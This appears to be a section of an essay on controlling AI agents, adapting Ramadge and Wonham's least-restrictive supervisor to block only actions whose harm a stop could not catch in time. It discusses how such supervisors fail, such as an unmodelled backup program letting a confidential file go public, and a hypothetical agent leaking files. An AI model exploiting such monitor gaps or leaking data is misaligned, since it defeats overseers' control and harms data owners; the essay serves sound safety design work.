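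### Barring only what a stop cannot undo

An operator can use different regimes for different actions. A sensible compromise is to bar only the actions after which a stop would come too late and leave the agent free to take the rest. In the 1980s, the control theorists Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham worked out how to compute a supervisor that forbids no more than necessary.

They described a system, such as a factory, as a set of states and a set of events that lead from one state to another. The supervisor can block some events, such as a machine starting, but not others, such as a machine breaking down. In a simple version, the method has four steps:

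1. Collect the states that must never occur. Call this set *B*.
2. Add every state from which an event that the supervisor cannot block leads into *B*.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to add.
4. Block an event only if it would lead into *B*.

If the system starts outside the final set, it never enters it. The supervisor is also the least restrictive safe one, because it blocks an event only if that event would lead to a state where it could no longer guarantee preventing the harm. Schneider's halting monitor can only end a run, whereas this supervisor can block one event and let the rest of the work continue.

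To apply this to an AI agent, designers would have to account for how long a stop takes. Let *T* be the shortest time in which an action could lead to irreversible harm through events the supervisor cannot block. The agent's later actions do not count, because the supervisor will check each of them. The supervisor would allow the action only if *T* is longer than the stopping time.

Suppose the stopping time is 50 minutes, and a program that the supervisor cannot block publishes the contents of a shared folder every midnight. The supervisor lets the agent copy a confidential file into the folder at 3 p.m., because staff have nine hours to notice and remove it. The supervisor blocks the same action from 11:10 p.m. until midnight. It never lets the agent post the file directly on a public website, and it does not interfere when the agent reads, edits or tests code inside its sandbox. This keeps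 *f* low, because the agent loses only the actions for which *s* would be close to zero. But staff must be able to achieve the stopping time in practice, and the nine hours do not help if the monitor overlooks the copied file.

The calculation also requires a model of the world that includes every event that matters. If the supervisor's model omits a backup program that copies the shared folder to a public server every five minutes, the supervisor will allow the agent to copy the file in the afternoon, and the file will be public before anyone can react. Designers could guard against such gaps by assuming any folder might become public at any moment, but the supervisor would then bar the agent from putting confidential files in any folder, and the safety tax would return.

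Even a complete model may be too large to use. Twenty online services with ten possible states each have 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, and the method has to determine which are dangerous. Engineers can sometimes avoid listing them all by analyzing parts of the system separately, but this works less well when an agent can connect any service to any other.

Auto mode is a rough approximation of such a supervisor. Its classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment, and Anthropic has been giving it a little of the context it needs to judge them. The classifier checks whether the destination is public or private before the agent uploads code, and it receives a list of unsaved changes before the agent runs a command that discards changes. With this information, it can permit an action in one situation and block it in another, while a simple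 list would have to treat both the same way.

This approach is most promising where people already understand what an action can lead to. Mateusz includes this condition in his proposal because designers cannot bound a system's effects in a field they do not know well. He thinks this rules out high-risk fields that people still understand poorly, such as automated AI safety research. Some subtasks might still qualify if people can reliably check the results.
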